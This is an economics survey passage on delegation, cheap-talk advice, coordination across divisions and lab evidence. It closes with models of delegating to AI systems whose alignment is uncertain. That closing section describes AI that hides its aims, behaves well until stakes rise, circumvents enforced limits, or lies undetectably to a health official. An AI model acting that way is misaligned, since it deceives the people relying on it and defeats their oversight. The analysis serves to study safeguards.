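For biases up to 1/2, the owner can avoid these difficulties and give up little by using the ordinary cap of 1 − b. The cap never lets the plant miss her ideal by more than b, so it has the same worst-case loss as full delegation, and no other fixed set does better. At a bias of 0.2, the best random rule would reduce that worst-case loss by only 2%, while the cap does about 23% better than that rule on average if all states are equally likely.

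## Who should decide when several decisions have to fit together?

So far the owner has mostly needed one manager's information. Suppose now that her company sells one car in the North and another in the South, and each region has its own manager. Only the manager of a region knows what length of car its buyers want. The company saves money if the two cars are similar, because they can share parts, but similar cars suit local tastes less well.

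If the owner centralizes, both managers report to headquarters and she chooses both cars. If she decentralizes, the managers talk to each other and then each chooses his own car. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that she should decentralize, even when shared parts matter a great deal, if each manager cares enough about the other's division.

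### The model

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the lengths that northern and southern buyers want, measured as differences from the average. They are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range centred on zero. If the company builds cars of length y₁ and y₂, the profits of the two divisions, apart from a constant, are

π₁ = −(y₁ − θ₁)² − δ(y₁ − y₂)²

π₂ = −(y₂ − θ₂)² − δ(y₁ − y₂)².

The first term is the loss from a car that doesn't suit local buyers. The second is the loss from cars that differ from each other, and δ measures how much coordination matters.

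Headquarters maximises π₁ + π₂. The northern manager maximises λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂, where λ lies between 1/2 and 1, and the southern manager maximises the same sum with the weights reversed. Everyone has the same aims when λ is 1/2, and each manager cares only about his own division when λ is 1. All reports are cheap talk, and the owner can promise only who will decide, so she can't set caps.

### How coordination changes what managers say

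Suppose λ is 1, northern buyers want a car 10 cm longer than average, and the northern manager expects southern buyers to want one of average length. He would like both cars to be 10 cm longer than average.

If he tells the owner the truth and δ is 1, she makes the northern car 6 cm longer and the southern car 4 cm longer. He would rather she believed that his buyers want an extra 15 cm, because she would then choose 9 cm and 6 cm. If δ rises to 4, the truth gets him only 5.3 cm, since she pulls the two cars closer together, and he would like her to believe 18 cm. When coordination matters more, she responds less to what he says about his region, so he has more reason to exaggerate.

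Under decentralization, the northern manager chooses his own car's length and talks only to influence the southern one. If δ is 1 and the southern manager believes an honest report, he lengthens his car by 3.3 cm. The northern manager would have to convince him that the figure was 30 cm to get the full 10. If δ is 4, the southern manager cares more about matching the northern car and lengthens his own by 4.4 cm, so a claim of 22.5 cm would be enough. Here a greater need for coordination makes the listener more responsive, so the speaker has less reason to exaggerate.

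More generally, a manager would like to overstate his state by a fraction x, which is

(2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ)

when he reports to headquarters and

(2λ − 1)(λ + δ)/(λ(1 − λ) + δ)

when he talks to the other manager. Neither listener would believe such claims, so he reports only intervals, which are shortest near the average, where nobody disagrees. His reports leave a share x/(3 + 4x) of the original variance unresolved.

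| Need for coordination δ | What he wants headquarters to believe | What he wants the other manager to believe | Variance left after reports to headquarters | Variance left after talk between managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 cm | 30 cm | 10% | 18% |
| 4 | 18 cm | 22.5 cm | 13% | 16% |
| 20 | 19.5 cm | 20.5 cm | 14% | 15% |

Headquarters always gets better reports than the two managers do, because its aims lie between theirs. But this advantage disappears as coordination becomes more important.

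### When decentralization wins

The owner also needs good reports more than the managers do. Everything she knows about the two regions comes from the managers' reports, while each manager knows his own buyers exactly and needs the other's report only to predict what the other car will be like. The drawback of letting the managers decide is that they adapt their cars too much to their own regions.

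When δ is 1, even a fully informed headquarters would lose, per division, 0.400 times the variance of local tastes, because no pair of cars can match each other and also suit everyone. The table shows the additional losses from vague reports and biased decisions, in the same units.

| Weight on own division λ | Who decides | Added by vague reports | Added by biased decisions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
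| 0.6 | Headquarters | 0.021 | 0 | 0.421 |
| 0.6 | The managers | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | Headquarters | 0.054 | 0 | 0.454 |
| 0.9 | The managers | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.478 |

The managers are vaguer with each other than with headquarters, but the vagueness between them does less harm. At a λ of 0.6, this advantage outweighs the small bias in their decisions, but at 0.9 it doesn't.

Alonso and colleagues prove that decentralization is better for every positive δ if λ is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.607). At the upper limit, a manager values a dollar of his own division's profit about one and a half times as much as a dollar of the other's. Decentralization is also better for every λ above 1/2 if δ is below about 0.193. If δ is larger, headquarters should decide when λ exceeds a cutoff, which falls from 1 towards 0.607 as δ grows. The cutoff is about 0.66 when δ is 1.

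The result resembles Dessein's for a single decision, but decentralization is only slightly better when coordination matters a lot. With λ at 0.6 and δ at 4, the loss is 0.4952 under decentralization and 0.4955 under centralization. As δ grows without limit, the two losses converge, because everyone wants identical cars and the managers' reports to each other are as good as their reports to headquarters.

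The result is also weaker if one manager chooses first. The follower can then match the leader's car, but the leader adapts more closely to his own buyers because he knows the follower will adjust, and the follower exaggerates more beforehand to influence him. For any λ above 1/2, headquarters is then better once coordination is important enough. For any given δ, though, decentralization is still better if the managers are close enough to unbiased.

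Companies that decentralize successfully also seem to adjust λ. Before 1918, division managers at General Motors received a share of their own division's profits, regardless of what the company earned. Alfred Sloan later set up committees where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, and a bonus plan that also rewarded managers for the company's profit. He thought the bonus plan was almost as important as the committees. BP's exploration business took similar steps after it split into almost 50 units in the early 1990s. These histories fit the model, but they don't show what centralization would have achieved.

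Centralization does better in other models. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2015), in *Organizing to Adapt and Compete*, find that a centralized firm can adapt better to local information than a decentralized one, even if its lower-level managers know more and conflicts are negligible. Stronger competition, which makes adaptation more important, can therefore favour centralization. In Liu and Migrow's (2022) *When does centralization undermine adaptation?*, managers have to gather their information and can back it with evidence. Centralization may then always be better if the managers know how much weight headquarters gives each division.

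### Unequal divisions

Two further arrangements become useful when the divisions differ. The owner can choose one car herself and leave the other to its manager, or she can let one manager choose both. *Governing Adaptation* (Rantakari 2008) compares these arrangements with centralization and decentralization, assuming that each manager cares only about his own division.

Suppose a car that misses local tastes by a given length costs either division the same amount, while a mismatch of that length between the two cars costs the North a quarter as much and the South four times as much. The northern manager can then mostly ignore the South, while the southern manager has to follow him. If southern buyers want an extra 10 cm and northern buyers don't, the managers make the southern car only 2.4 cm longer and the northern one 0.5 cm longer, even if both know all the facts. The owner would choose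 5.5 cm for the southern car and 4.5 cm for the northern one.

She can nearly achieve this by taking over only the northern car. She cares about the South's losses, so she brings the northern car's length closer to the southern car's. With full information, the southern car then becomes 5.7 cm longer and the northern one 4.6 cm longer. If she took over both cars, she would also depend on reports about southern tastes. Rantakari finds that when adaptation is equally valuable to both divisions but one needs coordination sufficiently more than the other, headquarters should take over the one that needs it less.

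The advice changes if the South needs matching parts so badly that its buyers' tastes hardly matter. The owner should then leave the northern car to its manager and take over the southern one, or let the northern manager choose both. If the northern manager chooses both, he makes both cars the length that northern buyers want, so they match and nobody has to report anything. The southern manager would also make them match, but at the length his own buyers want, which is worth less to the company. Other things being equal, control over both decisions should therefore go to the manager who needs coordination less.

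A division should also get more authority if it is larger than the other or faces more variable conditions. But if two divisions are identical and conditions become more variable for both, the best arrangement stays the same. This contradicts the common argument that volatile markets call for decentralization.

### Choosing what the managers know

An owner who leaves both decisions to her managers can still influence what they tell each other. In *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026), an AI assistant has the company's overall forecast and relays messages between two managers. Each manager knows whether his region needs more or less activity and how strong a response he favours.

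If the assistant reveals a high enough forecast before the managers report, a manager with moderate aims gains by claiming to want a stronger response than he does, because his colleague will then move further in his direction. The managers can still report local conditions honestly if they both agree with the company on the direction of the change. When coordination matters little, the company may therefore do better with a vaguer forecast, which keeps reports about preferences honest too.

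When coordination matters a lot, the company should reveal the whole forecast and do without reports about preferences. A manager who learns what his colleague wants will accommodate him, even if the company doesn't share the colleague's aim. Sinchaisri and Wang note that a human go-between with the same information could do the assistant's job. They also find that the company's best forecast policy can leave both managers worse off than if they had talked directly without any forecast.

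### One decision that affects two divisions

Sometimes the divisions share a single decision, such as how much to produce. In *Information and Authority in Multi-Divisional Organizations*, Deimen (2023) considers a production division that knows its own costs and a sales division that knows its own costs and market demand. Each wants a quantity that suits demand and its own costs. Headquarters cares about a weighted average of their profits.

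If demand and each division's costs are equally uncertain, production should decide only when headquarters gives its profit more than about 77% of the weight, and sales should decide when its profit gets more than about 56%. Otherwise, headquarters should listen to both divisions and decide itself. If the variance of demand is four times that of each division's costs, sales should decide once its profit has about 32% of the weight, even though production's profit then has about twice as much.

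Letting the sales division decide can be best even when headquarters cares only about production's profit. With demand as variable as in the last example, this happens if the variance of production's costs is at most a third of the variance of sales' costs. The sales division's advice mixes news about demand with news about its own costs, and nobody else can separate the two, so its reports are vague. When it makes the decision itself, it uses everything it knows about demand.

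Headquarters can sometimes do better by keeping the sales division from learning its own costs. Sales then has no reason to distort what it says about demand, and headquarters has less reason to let it decide.

### One manager and two linked activities

Linked decisions also matter when only one manager has information. Suppose the owner has to choose the size of a plant, y₁, and of its sales force, y₂, and both should be larger when demand θ is stronger. In Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, her payoff, apart from a constant, is

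−(y₁ − θ)² − (y₂ − θ)² + 2cy₁y₂.

If c is positive, the activities are complements, so doing more of one makes the other more worthwhile. If c is negative, they are substitutes, as two plants serving the same market might be. The manager's payoff has the same form, with (1 + a)θ in place of θ. If a is 0.25, he wants what she would want if demand were 25% stronger.

If the owner controls both activities, the expert would like to overstate demand by 25%. Suppose she gives him control of the sales force and c is 0.5. She expects him to hire too many salespeople, and a larger sales force makes a larger plant worthwhile, so she builds a bigger plant than she otherwise would. Her choice is now closer to the plant he wants, and he would like to overstate demand by only 15%, so his advice improves even though she has promised him nothing about the plant.

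With substitutes, when he does too much of one activity, she cuts back the other. If c is −0.3, he wants to overstate demand by 40% once they share control, so his advice gets worse. Alonso proves that, for every value of c in the model, sharing control improves communication for complements and worsens it for substitutes.

Getting better advice can justify giving up control of one activity. When a = 0.25 and c = 0.5, the owner loses 0.84 times the variance of demand if she shares control and 1.00 times the variance if she keeps or delegates both activities. Sharing is best only when the conflict is moderate. With c still at 0.5, she should delegate both activities if a is positive but below 0.20, and keep both if a is above about 0.34. She should never share control over substitutes, or with a manager who wants less of both activities than she does.

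Sharing control helps only because it improves his advice. If his reports were equally vague under every arrangement, sharing control would never be the best choice, because whenever his bias was small enough for her to give up one activity, she would give up both.

The parties may also disagree more about one activity than the other. Habermacher, in *Essays on Strategic Communication*, finds that a decision maker who gives up a controversial decision can motivate an expert to share information about less controversial ones. When the same facts bear on both kinds of decision, the expert may hide them from a decision maker who would use them against him on the controversial one. If she no longer makes that decision, he can share them without that risk.

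## What do people and firms do when they face this choice?

In laboratory experiments, people who can either ask for advice or delegate often keep the decision, even when delegating would be better in theory. Some are right to do so, because experts give more informative advice than the simplest cheap-talk equilibria predict. Others keep control even though they expect to earn less that way.

### An experiment with three projects

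Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof studied the choice between advice and delegation within limits, with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. Each participant played a principal or an agent and met a randomly chosen partner each round. The principal needed one of three projects, A, B or C. The best project depended on which of four states had occurred, and only the agent knew the state. The table shows the points each project gave the principal and the agent, in that order.

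| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

In the first three states, both players want the same project. In state 4, the principal wants A and the agent wants C, with B as a compromise. The experimenters set the alignment, the chance that one of the first three states occurs, to 0.75, 0.6 or 0.4. The first three states were always equally likely.

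A principal who delegated could choose which projects to allow. Forbidding C guaranteed the compromise in state 4 but ruled out the best project in state 3. Allowing only A amounted to deciding alone. In theory, she should allow all three projects if the alignment is above 0.7, only A and B if it is between about 0.52 and 0.7, and only A if it is lower.

### How advice can beat any delegation set

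Cheap talk can do better than the best delegation set only if at least one player sometimes chooses at random. That can happen in this experiment because it has a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which both players do so.

Suppose the alignment is 0.6. The agent tells the truth in states 1, 2 and 3. In state 4 he hides the conflict by claiming state 2 with probability 6/11 and state 3 with probability 5/11. When the principal hears "state 2", she chooses B. When she hears "state 3", the claim is true in only 11 out of 21 cases. This makes A and C equally good for her, and she chooses C with probability 7/11 and A with probability 4/11. An agent in state 4 expects 80 points from either lie, so he is willing to choose between them at random.

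The principal expects about 75.3 points in this equilibrium, compared with 70 under the best delegation set. The risk of getting A keeps the agent from always claiming state 3 when the state is 4, so the principal gets the compromise in about half of those cases. She also gets C in most cases where both of them want it. An agent with the right to decide faces no such risk, and if C is allowed, he takes it whenever state 4 occurs.

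At an alignment of 0.75, the same kind of mixed equilibrium gives her 74.1 points, compared with 72.5 under full delegation. But a less informative equilibrium without randomising gives her 67.5. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether she will delegate, because that depends on which equilibrium she expects. At 0.4, the mixed equilibrium doesn't exist, and in theory advice conveys no information.

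### What the principals did

Participants played 20 rounds with advice and 20 rounds with delegation before principals could choose between the two. The table shows how many projects principals allowed in the last ten rounds of compulsory delegation.

| Projects allowed | Alignment 0.75 | Alignment 0.6 | Alignment 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Two | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| One | 5% | 23% | 42% |

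Principals gave less discretion when interests were less aligned, as the ally principle predicts. At alignment levels of 0.75 and 0.6, about two thirds of their choices allowed the right number of projects. At 0.4, most principals allowed too many. Under the experiment's payoffs, a principal who allows all three projects at that level earns 39 fewer points on average than one who always chooses A, and a principal who allows A and B earns 9 fewer.

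The agents mostly used their discretion to benefit themselves. When all three projects were available in state 4, they chose C in at least three quarters of cases. They seldom punished a principal for restricting them. When the principal had forbidden C but both players would have wanted it, agents chose A instead of B out of spite in at most 10% of cases.

When principals could choose between the two arrangements, they delegated in 37% of cases at an alignment of 0.75, 35% at 0.6 and 29% at 0.4. These differences are not statistically significant. Alignment had a much clearer effect on how many projects they allowed when they delegated. In some later rounds, principals could delegate only without limits, and they did so in 15% of cases at 0.6 and 6% at 0.4, though in theory full delegation was worse than deciding alone at both levels.

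Whether principals were wrong to keep the decision depends on what they earned by keeping it. The next table compares their actual and predicted average gains, in points, over always choosing A. The actual gains come from the rounds in which principals could not choose the arrangement. The predictions assume the best equilibrium and the best delegation set.

| Alignment | Advice, predicted | Advice, actual | Delegation, predicted | Delegation, actual |
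|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24.1 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| 0.6 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 | −9.5 |

At 0.6, principals earned almost nine points more with advice than with delegation, so those who kept the decision were right to do so. At the other two levels, the difference is not significant. Principals also seem to have learned from experience, as those who had earned relatively more under delegation were more likely to choose it later. Their preference for advice in this experiment can therefore be explained without assuming that they valued control for its own sake.

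### How honest the advice was

In the three states where interests agreed, agents told the truth or recommended the best project in at least 92% of cases. In state 4, they were honest in 2% of cases when alignment was 0.75, 7% when it was 0.6 and 12% when it was 0.4. In the remaining cases, they nearly always pointed the principal towards B or C.

This pattern resembles the mixed equilibrium, but the frequencies differ. At 0.75, agents in state 4 should have claimed state 3 or recommended C in 91% of cases, but they did so in 54%. Principals were also too sceptical, responding to this message with C in 50% of cases at 0.75 and 35% at 0.6, instead of the predicted 64%.

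At 0.4, where the theory predicts that advice carries no information, agents still told the truth whenever interests agreed. But principals trusted them too much. When an agent claimed state 2 or recommended B, principals usually chose B, even though state 2 had occurred only about a quarter of the time, too rarely to make B worth choosing. They would have earned more by ignoring the advice.

Agents may be honest because a few principals believe whatever they hear. Suppose all the other principals always choose A at this alignment. An agent in state 2 then gets nothing from most principals whatever he says, but he gets 100 points from a believer if he tells the truth. Even a small number of believers therefore gives purely selfish agents a reason to be honest when interests agree.

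Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof looked for such people in a separate game, in which one player gained by exaggerating a number to another. There, 34% of the agents never lied and 47% of the principals believed every message, but their behavior in this game barely predicted their behavior in the main experiment. The form of the message had some effect. At an alignment of 0.6, agents who could only make statements about the state were honest about state 4 in 16% of cases, compared with 2.5% for agents who could only recommend a project.

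The experiment shows that people can use limited discretion sensibly, and that advice remains useful when conflicts of interest arise only occasionally. It provides little evidence about Dessein's result for small biases, because the agent in the experiment has no reason to lie in most states and a strong reason to lie in one.

### Keeping authority when delegation would pay

In an earlier experiment, *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) let principals choose only between getting advice and delegating fully. They used two games, which Dominguez Martinez and Sloof describe in more detail. In one, the agent's favourite action was the worst for the principal, but the two agreed about the other three. The agent could therefore give honest advice, and the principal could use it without choosing the harmful action. Principals almost always kept the decision, and agents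 told them the truth.

Dominguez Martinez and Sloof point out that forbidding the harmful action would have served the principal just as well. So a principal who refused to delegate fully in this game might still have been willing to delegate within limits.

The other game had no harmful action, but the agent wanted the principal to believe the same thing whatever he knew. His advice should therefore have been worthless, and delegation was better for her. Most principals delegated, but a substantial minority kept the decision.

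Lai and Lim explain this with a level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A principal who thinks her agent is less than fully strategic expects to learn something from him, so she keeps the decision. She is partly right, because some agents did give useful information. Earlier cheap-talk experiments also found that people reveal more than the theory predicts. A principal may therefore keep the decision because she reasonably expects some honesty, which makes it hard to tell from such games whether she also likes having control.

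### Research and the fear of being overruled

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested Aghion and Tirole's model, in which both parties do research and whoever has the right to decide can overrule the other. The study measured what principals expected from their agents.

Each pair of participants saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid 10 points to each player. Among the hidden cards, one was best for the principal, one was best for the agent, and the rest paid nothing. Each player's best card paid that player 40 points, and the experimenters varied how much it paid the other. Each player could pay for a chance to learn where all the cards were, at a cost that rose more and more steeply as that chance increased.

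| Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Should she delegate? | How often she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | No | 16.3% |
| 20 | 20 | No | 13.9% |
| 35 | 35 | Yes | 35.5% |
| 35 | 20 | Yes | 42.7% |

Principals delegated more when the agent's favourite card paid them more, but still far less often than they should have. In the last case, principals who delegated earned 26.6 points on average, compared with 18.4 for those who didn't, and agents also earned more under delegation.

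Principals who delegated might have differed from those who didn't, so Fehr and colleagues also used principals' own beliefs about how much research the agent would do. In 92% of the last-row cases where a principal kept the decision, she could have expected to earn more by delegating and then doing the amount of research that was best for her. In 75% of them, she would have gained by delegating even if she then did no research.

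More practice only partly corrected people's tendency to delegate too little. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, the delegation rate rose at first and then levelled off, averaging 56.5% over the last 25 rounds.

Fehr and colleagues think many principals disliked the prospect of being overruled. Principals who delegated, found their own favourite card and then saw the agent choose another were less likely to delegate in the next round, even though the agent's favourite paid them the same as if they had learned nothing. Principals also delegated more often in a version where they could not become informed after delegating, and so could not be overruled, even though they gained less from delegating there.

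The right to decide also affected research more strongly than Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. People who had the right did too much research, while between 30% and 50% of those without it did none, although a little research cost almost nothing. Handing over authority may therefore encourage the new decision-maker to do research, but it can also discourage the old one more than the model predicts.

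### The value of control for its own sake

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that a large majority of participants valued control in itself, apart from the money it brings and the risk it involves. They first found the point at which a principal was just willing to delegate. At that point, keeping the decision and delegating it gave her two gambles that she considered equally good. They later asked her to value the same two gambles with no decision right attached to either. If she now valued the delegation gamble more highly, she must have been giving up something to keep the right to decide.

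Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. On average, teams valued decision rights as much as individuals did, so leaving the choice to a committee may not remove the problem.

People may value a decision right because they like choosing, like having power over others, or don't want others to interfere. *Freedom, Power and Interference*, by Neri and Rommeswinkel, reports an experiment designed to separate these motives, which found that dislike of interference was the strongest. This fits the behaviour of the principals who stopped delegating after an agent overruled them.

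A preference for control could make the most difference when the agent is nearly loyal. In the uniform-quadratic example, the owner gains 0.0208 by delegating instead of asking for advice if the manager's bias is 0.1, but only 0.0032 if it is 0.01. If making the decision herself were worth 0.01 to her, she would let the more biased manager decide and ask the more loyal one only for advice. The experiments show that their participants have such a preference, but not how strong it would be for an executive deciding about a plant that costs millions.

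### Decisions that have to fit together

The theory of how two divisions coordinate assumes that people correctly use whatever they learn. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019) tested this in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, with participants in Mexico City and payoffs like those of the two car divisions. In some groups, the two agents talked to each other and then made their own decisions. In others, a principal made both decisions and earned the average of the agents' payoffs.

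Evdokimov and Garfagnini found that communication was close to what the theory predicts, but decisions were not. Agents who decided for themselves put too much weight on matching each other's decisions, and principals put too little weight on making the two decisions match. The researchers attribute 94% of the avoidable losses to these decisions and 6% to poor communication.

Agents and principals each overreacted to the part of the problem they were unsure about. Agents knew their own needs but not what the other agent would do, while principals controlled both decisions but didn't know the divisions' needs. When the experimenters told everyone both divisions' needs, these errors disappeared on average.

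Participants didn't choose who made the decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an owner would choose the right arrangement. It also doesn't test the prediction that decentralization is better when managers care enough about each other's division, because each manager's payoff depended only on his own division.

Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, found that how people communicate can matter more than the theory predicts. In their game, two agents gained by taking the same action but preferred different ones, and only they knew which action would give the group the most. They could always settle on a safe compromise that required no information but gave up some of the possible gains.

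In theory, a manager who decides for both agents should learn nothing from them. When agents could only choose messages from a fixed list, they often lied, and the manager's decisions did no better than the safe compromise. When all three could chat freely, the agents almost never lied, and the manager's decisions achieved about half of the gains beyond the compromise. When the agents made their own decisions, free chat also helped them coordinate, but they too often settled for the safe compromise.

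Brandts and Cooper then gave participants a richer list of messages that imitated several features of chat. The list reduced lying by less than half as much as real conversation did, and the groups earned no more than before. The reason free conversation has such an effect remains unclear, but experiments that allow only a few fixed messages may make advice look worse than it would be in a firm where people can talk. The groups in this experiment stayed together for many rounds, so the result may not carry over to strangers who meet once.

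### Legislative committees

Legislatures also choose between advice and a form of limited delegation. Under a closed rule, they can't amend a committee's bill, while under an open rule, they hear the committee's advice and can then pass any bill.

Battaglini, Lai, Lim and Wang (2019), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested both rules with two biased committee members who knew more than the legislature. The members gave useful information despite their biases, but less of it when the biases were more extreme. This supports the basic theory of advice. However, the legislature can compare what the two members say, which the owner with a single manager cannot do.

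### Hiring tests and trust in firms

Firms rarely assign decision rights at random, so field evidence is harder to interpret. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Hiring managers saw the test's recommendation but could overrule it. They might have had good reasons to do so, such as something they noticed in an interview.

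Workers stayed longer in their jobs after the firms introduced the test. But among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled it more often hired workers who left sooner. On average, the managers' extra information did not make up for their biases or mistakes, and the firms might have gained by limiting how often managers could overrule the test. The data don't separate bias from honest error. In the model with the owner and the manager, only bias would make the manager's advice vague, so the study can't show whether firms should let managers advise on applicants rather than choose them.

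Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, measured how much freedom headquarters gave plant managers over investment, hiring, production and sales at almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. Firms based in regions where people trust each other more gave their plant managers more freedom. Multinationals also delegated more to subsidiaries in countries that people in the firm's home country trusted more.

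We would expect this if owners delegate more to managers whose aims they believe are close to their own. But trust might also make plant managers more confident that headquarters won't overrule them, and the theory of informal promises predicts more delegation in that case too.

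## How much discretion should an AI system get if its alignment is uncertain?

Suppose the owner replaces her regional manager with an AI system that estimates demand and can order the plant itself. She let the manager decide because he knew more than she did and wanted nearly the same plant as she did. She may trust the AI's estimates just as much but know far less about what it is trying to achieve. Three recent models suggest that she can still gain from using the AI if she limits what it decides, what it sees, or how much its advice can change her decision.

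### Which assumptions hold for AI

The case for full delegation depends on the bias being small and known. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that the principal knows an AI's bias. Developers may train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may hide its aims. Even if the bias is probably small, the principal can't rule out a very large one.

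With quadratic losses, a small chance of a large bias can outweigh everything else. Suppose the AI is perfectly loyal with probability 95%, but there is a 5% chance that it wants every plant to be $15 million too big. Full delegation then costs the owner 0.05 × 1.5², or 0.113, which is more than the 0.083 she loses by deciding alone. If she sets a cap c below 1, her loss is

[(1 − c)³ + 0.05c³]/3,

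which is smallest at a cap of about 0.82, where it is only 0.011. Uncertainty about the bias can therefore rule out full delegation and still leave a strong case for delegation within limits.

The assumption that the agent knows more holds for many AI systems, but not for every task. If the AI's estimates are correct on average but imprecise, the variance of its errors adds to the b² that the owner loses by delegating. She should let it decide only if this sum is smaller than the loss from her own uncertainty.

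A limit is enforceable when someone can check it without relying on the AI, as a bank can check a spending limit. If the AI can get around the limit, constrained delegation becomes full delegation, and the owner's expected loss in the example rises from 0.011 to 0.113.

The theory also assumes the principal knows all the possible actions. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an AI may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating others. If the owner lists only what the AI may not do, she permits every option she hasn't thought of. Listing what it may do is safer, but it also rules out any good options she hasn't thought of.

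### Driverless cars and freeways

Driverless cars already operate within a delegation set. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its robotaxis from freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its cars kept running on city streets, where they still choose their own speed, lane and route.

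KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the order came after three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway and another apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. It will keep the new ban until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

The cars probably made mistakes rather than pursuing aims of their own, but a delegation set can prevent mistakes as well as biased choices. The regulator's choice of limit also matters. Anyone with a map can check whether a car is on a freeway, but a rule against entering construction zones works only if the car recognises them, which these cars had apparently failed to do.

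A good average record doesn't show that an AI should handle every situation. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's cars could have these crash rates and still make bad decisions in rare situations, such as a freeway closure. But the freeway ban could also cause harm if people who would have taken a robotaxi now travel with more dangerous human drivers.

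### Delegating every decision or only some

Herrmann and colleagues ask how well aligned an AI has to be before a principal should let it decide. In their account, whether to delegate depends on the AI's alignment, its accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), and its reach (the range of actions and decisions open to it).

The first case is an AI that shares the principal's values and may differ from her only in its beliefs. In 2021, Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved that she should be willing to let such an agent make every possible decision if and only if she "totally trusts" it. This means that if she learned that its estimate of any quantity was at least some number, her own estimate would be at least that number too. *Local Trust* explains a version of this condition for a single domain. For example, someone can defer to the Weather Service about tomorrow's rain without deferring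 to it about anything else.

If the AI's values may also differ from the principal's, delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the AI must prefer one action to another whenever the principal would if she knew exactly what the AI believes and values. If there were one exception, she could face a choice between those two actions that mattered only when the AI had those beliefs and values, and she would lose by letting the AI choose. The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the possible actions are varied enough for such a choice to arise.

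Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will have to accept or refuse a bet on it, at odds she doesn't yet know. The AI always estimates the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, but she believes that it rains every time the estimate is 60% and never when it is 40%. Whatever the odds turn out to be, she expects to do at least as well by letting the AI choose as by choosing without its estimate. But if the bet costs 0.9 and pays 1 when it rains, the AI would refuse it even after estimating 60%, while she would accept if she knew that estimate.

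Herrmann and colleagues also show how misalignment can cancel out an agent's advantage in accuracy. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and the principal can open it and receive that amount or leave it shut and get nothing. Deciding alone, she would open it and expect 2. The agent learns one of the two values that the box does not contain. If he shared her aims, letting him decide would raise her expected payoff to 2.33. In fact, he is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more or 3 less than she does, so he opens it either too often or too seldom. Her expected payoff from letting him decide is then 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

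Greater reach can make up for misalignment. In another example, the principal gets one of three boxes at random, with an expected payoff of 0.67. The agent has the same beliefs and values, but he can also get two better boxes, so the average payoff across his five boxes is 1.90. She would gain by delegating as long as he kept less than 1.23 for himself. If the agent's worst option is better for her than her own best one, she gains by delegating even to an agent who is trying to harm her. But greater reach can also give him options that are worse than any she would have faced.

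A principal who often faces the same kind of decision can learn from experience whether to delegate it. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning method settled on the better choice. They note that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high. It is also less reliable if the AI might deceptively behave well until the stakes are high enough.

### Limiting whom the AI can affect

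*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that wants either exactly what the principal wants or exactly the opposite. The principal might be a health official who must decide whom to treat. Her payoff is 1 for treating someone who benefits, −1 for treating someone who doesn't, and 0 for leaving someone untreated. She knows that the treatment helps 40% of people but not which ones. Without the AI she treats nobody and gets 0, because treating everybody would give her 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per person.

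The AI sees an attribute that divides people into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how likely the treatment is to help someone in each group. The official treats a group if the reported chance is at least one half. In the best case, the treatment helps everyone in the smaller group and the AI reports this, so the official gains 0.4.

In the worst case, the facts are the same but the AI lies. It reports that the treatment helps two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. The official can't detect the lie, because the report implies an overall success rate of 40% (two thirds of 60%), which she already knows to be correct. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6. She should therefore consult the AI only if she gives the worst case less than 40% of the weight in her decision.

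The official can reduce the danger by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer people. Suppose the attribute splits people into groups of 10% and 90%. The AI can't persuade her to treat the larger group, because even if it included everyone who benefits, they would make up only 44% of it. The most she can gain or lose is now 0.1.

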